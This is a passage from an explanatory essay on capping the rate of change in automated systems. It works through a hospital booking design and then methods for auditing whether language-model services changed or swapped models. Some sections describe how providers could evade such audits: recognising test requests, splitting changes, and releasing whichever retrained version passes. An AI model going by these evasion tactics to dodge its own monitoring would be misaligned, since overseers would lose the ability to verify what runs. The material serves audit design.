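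Fixed limits help people plan. A limit that applies only after unusual movement doesn't affect ordinary days, but someone has to define "unusual", and an error can trigger the limit. In theory, such a trigger can also weaken the magnet effect, as *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows for halts that depend on volatility instead of a set price.

A limit's time window matters too. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) found that in a simulated market, a price limit and a trading pause worked equally well with the same settings. But the price limit did worse if its time window was shorter than the time traders waited before cancelling unfilled orders. Blocked sell orders then piled up at several prices and kept the price from recovering. Mizuta and Yagi apply this result only to mistaken orders in individual shares, but a cap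 on software changes can also create a backlog that outlasts the cap.

Suppose a limit lets a hospital's average wait rise by one day. Every patient may then wait a day longer, or one in twenty may wait 20 days longer. A limit per patient prevents the second outcome but still lets a small fault reach everyone at once. A system may therefore need limits on both the average and the individual, though the two can interact badly. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that in one market collapse, the pull of price ceilings on individual shares grew sixfold as the whole market neared its own threshold, though only a small group of shares reached their ceilings.

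Limits should be stricter where people cannot leave. A shopper who dislikes a new price can go to another shop, and the first shop soon sees its sales fall. Patients of the only hospital in a district keep coming even when a change harms them, so the hospital doesn't get that warning and the patients cannot avoid the harm. If these differences lower *X* from 10% to 5% and raise *d* from 14 to 19 days, the cap falls from 0.5% to 0.2% a day.

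### A fast route for urgent repairs

An exemption for urgent repairs should let the operator restore an earlier version at any time and immediately fix any fault that is causing serious harm or that attackers could exploit. The fix should contain no other changes. It should still go to a small group first, even if only for minutes, because CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024 was also released through a fast channel.

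Someone outside the team then has to check whether the repair was urgent. The stock exchanges' plan has a similar procedure for some administrative changes. When a new exchange joined in August 2025, the amendment took effect on filing, and the SEC had 60 days to cancel it, according to PolicyRisk's *New Exchange Joins Volatility Squad*.

Review needs to include a penalty for false claims of urgency. Suppose that calling an ordinary change urgent saves a team 20 days, and that reviewers catch one false claim in four and reverse the change. The team still gains 15 days per false claim on average, so each caught claim would have to bring a 60-day freeze to cancel the advantage. If reviewers catch half of the false claims, a 20-day freeze is enough. The freeze must not block real repairs, and honest mistakes about urgency should not count as false claims, or engineers will hesitate when speed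 matters.

A high share of changes taking the fast route is a warning sign. If a third of a year's changes were treated as urgent, the definition of "urgent" may be too loose, the product too fragile or the ordinary cap too tight.

### A worked design for a hospital

Suppose a hospital, the only one within an hour's drive, uses software to book 2,000 routine visits a week. The software adjusts its own priorities to leave fewer slots empty. Patients wait 40 days on average, and the hospital tracks ten groups of patients, each with about 200 bookings a week. All the figures in this design are assumptions.

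The hospital's doctors judge that routine patients can wait 4 days longer without medical harm, so *X* is 4 days. The software may change its priorities only on Mondays, so each weekly report covers one set of priorities. Individual waits have a standard deviation of about 10 days, so a group's weekly average is accurate to about 0.7 days. The hospital sets an alarm to go off when a group's weekly average exceeds its average for the previous quarter by twice that, or 1.4 days.

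After two maximum rises, the alarm has about a 95% chance of going off, so *d* is 14 days. Staff need 6 days to find the cause, agree on a remedy and restore the old priorities. The formula gives 4 / 20 = 0.2 days per day, or 1.4 days a week. But three Mondays can fall within 20 days, and three rises of 1.4 days would exceed the 4-day limit. The cap is therefore a third of 4 days, rounded down to 1.3 days. Staff will have to look into about one false alarm a month.

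| What the hospital limits | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rise in any group's average wait | 1.3 days | Three rises stay within the 4 days that doctors accept |
| Total rise since January | 6 days | Doctors want averages below 50 days, and stopping at 46 leaves room for staff illness |
| Rise in waits for urgent referrals | None | No delay is tolerable, so *X* and the cap are both zero |
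| Moving a booked visit without consent | Once, and never in the last 14 days | Patients need two weeks to rearrange work and transport |
| Moved visits in the whole hospital | 300 a week | Two clerks can each phone 30 patients a day |
| First stage of a new software version | 10% of bookings for 10 weeks | Missed visits show up only after the appointment date |
| New software versions | 4 a year | Each needs the 10-week trial and 3 weeks for a decision |
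| First stage of an urgent repair | Half of bookings for 2 hours | These 40 bookings have a 98% chance of revealing a fault that hits one in ten |
| Review of an urgent repair | Within 7 days | The software changes its priorities at most once before the result |
| Freeze after a false claim of urgency | 13 weeks | This equals the time saved, if reviewers catch half of the false claims |

The limits on waits apply only to increases, because a patient can decline an earlier date. The limit on moving a booked visit applies in both directions, because an earlier appointment can clash with work as easily as a later one.

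A panel of doctors and patients resets the reference each January, and nobody from the software team may vote. In an epidemic, the panel may raise the limits for 30 days at a time, because with a third of the doctors ill, no schedule could keep waits below 46 days. The higher limits lapse unless the panel votes to renew them.

The 10-week trial is the biggest drawback of the design. By the end of it, nearly all patients booked in the first two weeks have had their appointments, and those 400 visits give about a 75% chance of detecting a rise in missed visits from 8% to 12%. A version with that fault would cause 8 extra missed visits for each week of bookings during the trial, compared with 80 after a full release. But if the new version would have cut the average wait by 2 days, withholding it from 1,800 patients a week for 10 weeks adds 36,000 days of waiting.

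The hospital could reduce this total by asking patients, a week after booking, to confirm that they can come. If unanswered messages predict missed visits, the trial could end after three weeks, and the total would fall to 10,800 days.

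## Checking that a limit is kept

Someone outside the hospital's software team must be able to check whether the booking software keeps to these limits. Waiting times are easy to check because they are in the booking records. Similarly, Germany's mandatory price reports let outsiders count a petrol station's price rises. Changes to a model are harder to check because most people who depend on it see only its answers.

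Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to sort letters into urgent and ordinary ones. The supplier has promised that no update will change the result for more than 2% of letters.

### What an auditor needs

The contract has to define what counts as one change. A workable definition covers every edit to weights, instructions, filters or settings that could give the same letter a different result, and counts edits released together as one change.

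The supplier also has to log every version and its settings so that later tampering is visible. The usual technique uses fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the supplier rewrites Monday's entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. The supplier could still recompute every later fingerprint, so it has to send the latest one to an outsider every day.

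Records that outsiders can verify are an established technology. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, cites Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites. *Atlas* (2025) applies the idea to AI by signing records of a model's weights and settings so that outsiders can verify them.

Such a log shows that nobody altered an entry later, but not that the entry was true. The supplier could log version 12 and run version 13. *AIBoMGen* (2026) raises a similar problem with model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. It calls these cards "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence".

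The auditor therefore has to test the live service too. This requires a fixed set of letters, the results a reference version gave for them, and a way to submit the letters so that the supplier cannot treat them specially.

### How many test cases

The auditor runs the same letters through the old and new versions and measures churn, the share of results that differ. In a small sample, chance can push this share above or below its true value. Let $p_0$ be the permitted churn of 2% and $p_1$ a churn of 4% that the auditor wants to catch. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of catching the breach, the number of letters is

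$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.230+0.165}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. Among 390 letters, an update at the 2% limit changes about 8 results, and one with 4% churn changes about 16. The auditor raises the alarm if 13 or more results change. Distinguishing 3% churn from 2% would take about 1,400 letters.

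The calculation assumes that a version always gives the same letter the same result. Language models often don't, partly because providers let chance influence the choice of words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes two further causes. Computers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the model's output for each one. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

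Suppose 3% of letters get a different result when the same version sorts them twice. An update that keeps to the 2% limit will seem to change about 5% of results. An auditor who reported a violation at 13 changed results would wrongly accuse an honest supplier about 95% of the time. The auditor can measure this noise by running the old version twice, and then look for a rise from 5% to 7%, which takes about 820 letters. With 10% noise, it takes about 1,700.

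### The test that contained only primes

A large test can still mislead if its cases are mostly of one kind. In the first edition of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Some news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

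All 500 numbers in the first test were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test, on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factor below 30. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-4's usual answer had changed, and testing only primes made this look like a lost ability.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and the fall in accuracy shrank to the better-known drop from 84% to 51%. Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the answers gives these shares of right answers:

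| Version of GPT-4 | Primes | Composites | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version's 51% is about what a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. The March version's 84% is harder to interpret. A model could correctly classify about two thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested by calling a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise. The critique left out these easy numbers, which may be why it found no real ability in either version.

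Much of the drop came from a change in how the model responded to an instruction to think step by step. With that instruction, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without it, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 51.0%, a drop of 9 points instead of 33.

The critique disputes that GPT-4 lost an ability, but not that its behaviour changed. That change mattered for software built on the old answers, whether or not an ability was lost. An audit of a limit on change should therefore report churn separately from accuracy.

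The benefits office's test set needs both urgent and ordinary letters. If the model answers freely worded questions, the auditor should also ask each one in several ways, so that a changed answer to one wording isn't mistaken for a lost skill. Scoring also needs care. In another of the 2023 tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the critique points out that the test failed programs for explanatory text around the code and didn't check whether the code itself was correct.

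### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered under different dates. A customer who has pinned a version worries instead about whether the service still runs that version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this and applied it to companies that run Meta's Llama models for customers. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. They gave the genuine model and the service the same 20 to 25 prompts, such as the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected about ten answers to each. They then calculated

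$$\text{distance} = \text{similarity within genuine} + \text{similarity within service} - 2\cdot\text{similarity across}$$

Similarity is the number of positions at which two texts have the same character. Suppose two genuine answers match in 200 positions on average, two answers from the service also match in 200, and a genuine answer matches one from the service in 150. The distance is 200 + 200 − 2 × 150 = 100. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 100 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 100.

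In trials on models with known alterations, such as compression to save memory, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services from nine companies differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one of the 11 would be expected by chance. All the services from Together AI, one of the companies tested, passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

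Compression, hidden watermarks and wrongly implemented settings also change a model's answers, so a difference in answers does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that different serving software can cause false alarms, and that a provider can weaken the test by swapping the model for only some requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. The method scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the genuine model. It then corrects for shifts that affect all answers alike, as a new setting would, and counts the answers that still stand out. Each test used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time for each of 26 honest services. When a provider switched the model for a tenth of requests, the method caught it at least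 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

In the other three set-ups, it detected the switch 42%, 33% and 0% of the time. All three switches were between a model and its previous release, the kind that matters most for a limit on updates.

Some tests don't need the model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requests simple choices, such as a random number from a list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit of 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, but the tester needs a trusted service for comparison. New settings alone can trigger an alarm, which is false if the limit covers only the model and not its settings. The test cannot identify what caused an alarm.

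The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that 11 of 24 reseller services failed an identity check. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service may pass once and switch models later.

### Continuous monitoring

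*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls for continuous audits because a platform can alter its model once an audit is over. A 5% false-alarm rate suits four audits a year, but in an hourly check it would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a much stricter threshold. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave for the first fragment of its reply. They reported a change only if the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

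Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. Comparing each day with the day before can also miss a slow drift.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid both problems. They look for prompts where a model's two most likely first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which word is more likely. They then compare later answers with a fixed reference sample. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

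### Tests that the operator can recognize

An operator that knows which requests come from the auditor can behave well on those requests alone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found.

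If an update changes the results for 16 of the 390 test letters, the supplier can cheat and pass by restoring the old results for just four of them. The auditor can catch this by sending some of the same letters through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the results. If the system always gives the same result for the same letter, the auditor would catch the cheating about 35% of the time with 40 letters and about 94% of the time with 200.

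Where ordinary accounts don't exist, as with hiring software, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test in a larger one. The operator answers, say, 4,000 cases, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor open 400 of the answers without the operator learning which ones. To change two answers in the real test, the operator would have to falsify about 20 on average. The method needs the operator's cooperation, which a regulator would have to require.

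Auditors can also use records of real decisions. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, recommend this for pricing software. They argue that source code gives little information about how a neural network behaves, and that simulated tests invite the kind of cheating Volkswagen used to pass emissions tests. They test for collusion, but an auditor could use the same records to count price changes.

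### Ways around a limit

An operator can also keep to the wording of a limit and defeat its purpose.

| Way around the limit | Example | Check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a change | Five updates with 2% churn each instead of one with 10% | Compare each version with a fixed one from January | Someone has to decide when improvements justify a new reference |
| Saving changes up | One release a quarter that contains three months of changes | Cap the churn of each release as well as the number of releases | A large improvement takes several quarters to arrive |
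| Moving the change | The same model with new instructions or a new filter | Test the answers that users receive | More false alarms, and the cause is harder to find |
| Calling it a repair | A new definition of "urgent" that goes out as a security fix | Run the test letters before and after, since a real repair changes few results besides the faulty ones | An outsider needs both versions and an engineer's time for each repair |
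| Preparing for the test | Ten retrained versions, of which the supplier releases the one that passes | Draw the test letters from a secret pool | The auditor has to record reference results for the whole pool |

Preparing for the test is especially hard to detect. As with the feeding-tube software, repeated attempts make passing by chance more likely. If ten versions each have 4% churn and their results are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one passes the 390-letter test.

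*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains why an auditor with the code and training data can't detect that someone picked a convenient model out of several. The auditor could find traces of weights edited by hand, but picking leaves none because retraining the model with the same code and data gives the same model. Testing on a secret pool of letters removes the advantage of picking, since a version picked for its results on known letters does no better on unknown ones.

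### Who could do the checking

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Expense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand logs and old versions if the law allows | High | Specialist staff | Japanese officials who searched Meta's ad library |
| Customer | Its own requests and answers | High, but it may depend on the supplier | Under a dollar for an identity test, plus staff time | The Romanian telephone-assistant company that tested OpenAI's replacement model |
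| Independent tester | The public service | High if it has no stake in a provider | From 14 cents a year per service | The researchers who monitored 189 services |
| Operator | Everything | None | Lowest for each check | Anthropic, which took weeks to notice faults in 2025 |

An operator with full access can still miss a problem. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude's answers and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

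Independent testers have to keep costs low. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year. The single-letter check would cost about 70 cents a year for five models. It shows only that something has changed, not whether the answers have become worse, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to run a fuller test.

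Testers also depend on the operator's goodwill. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped allowing very short replies from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though it still allowed them through its own API. Whatever the reason, this blocked the cheapest form of the check on OpenRouter.

An independent tester's alarms would be more useful if a regulator held the operator's log. The regulator could look up the date of each alarm in the log, and if it showed no change that day, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy.
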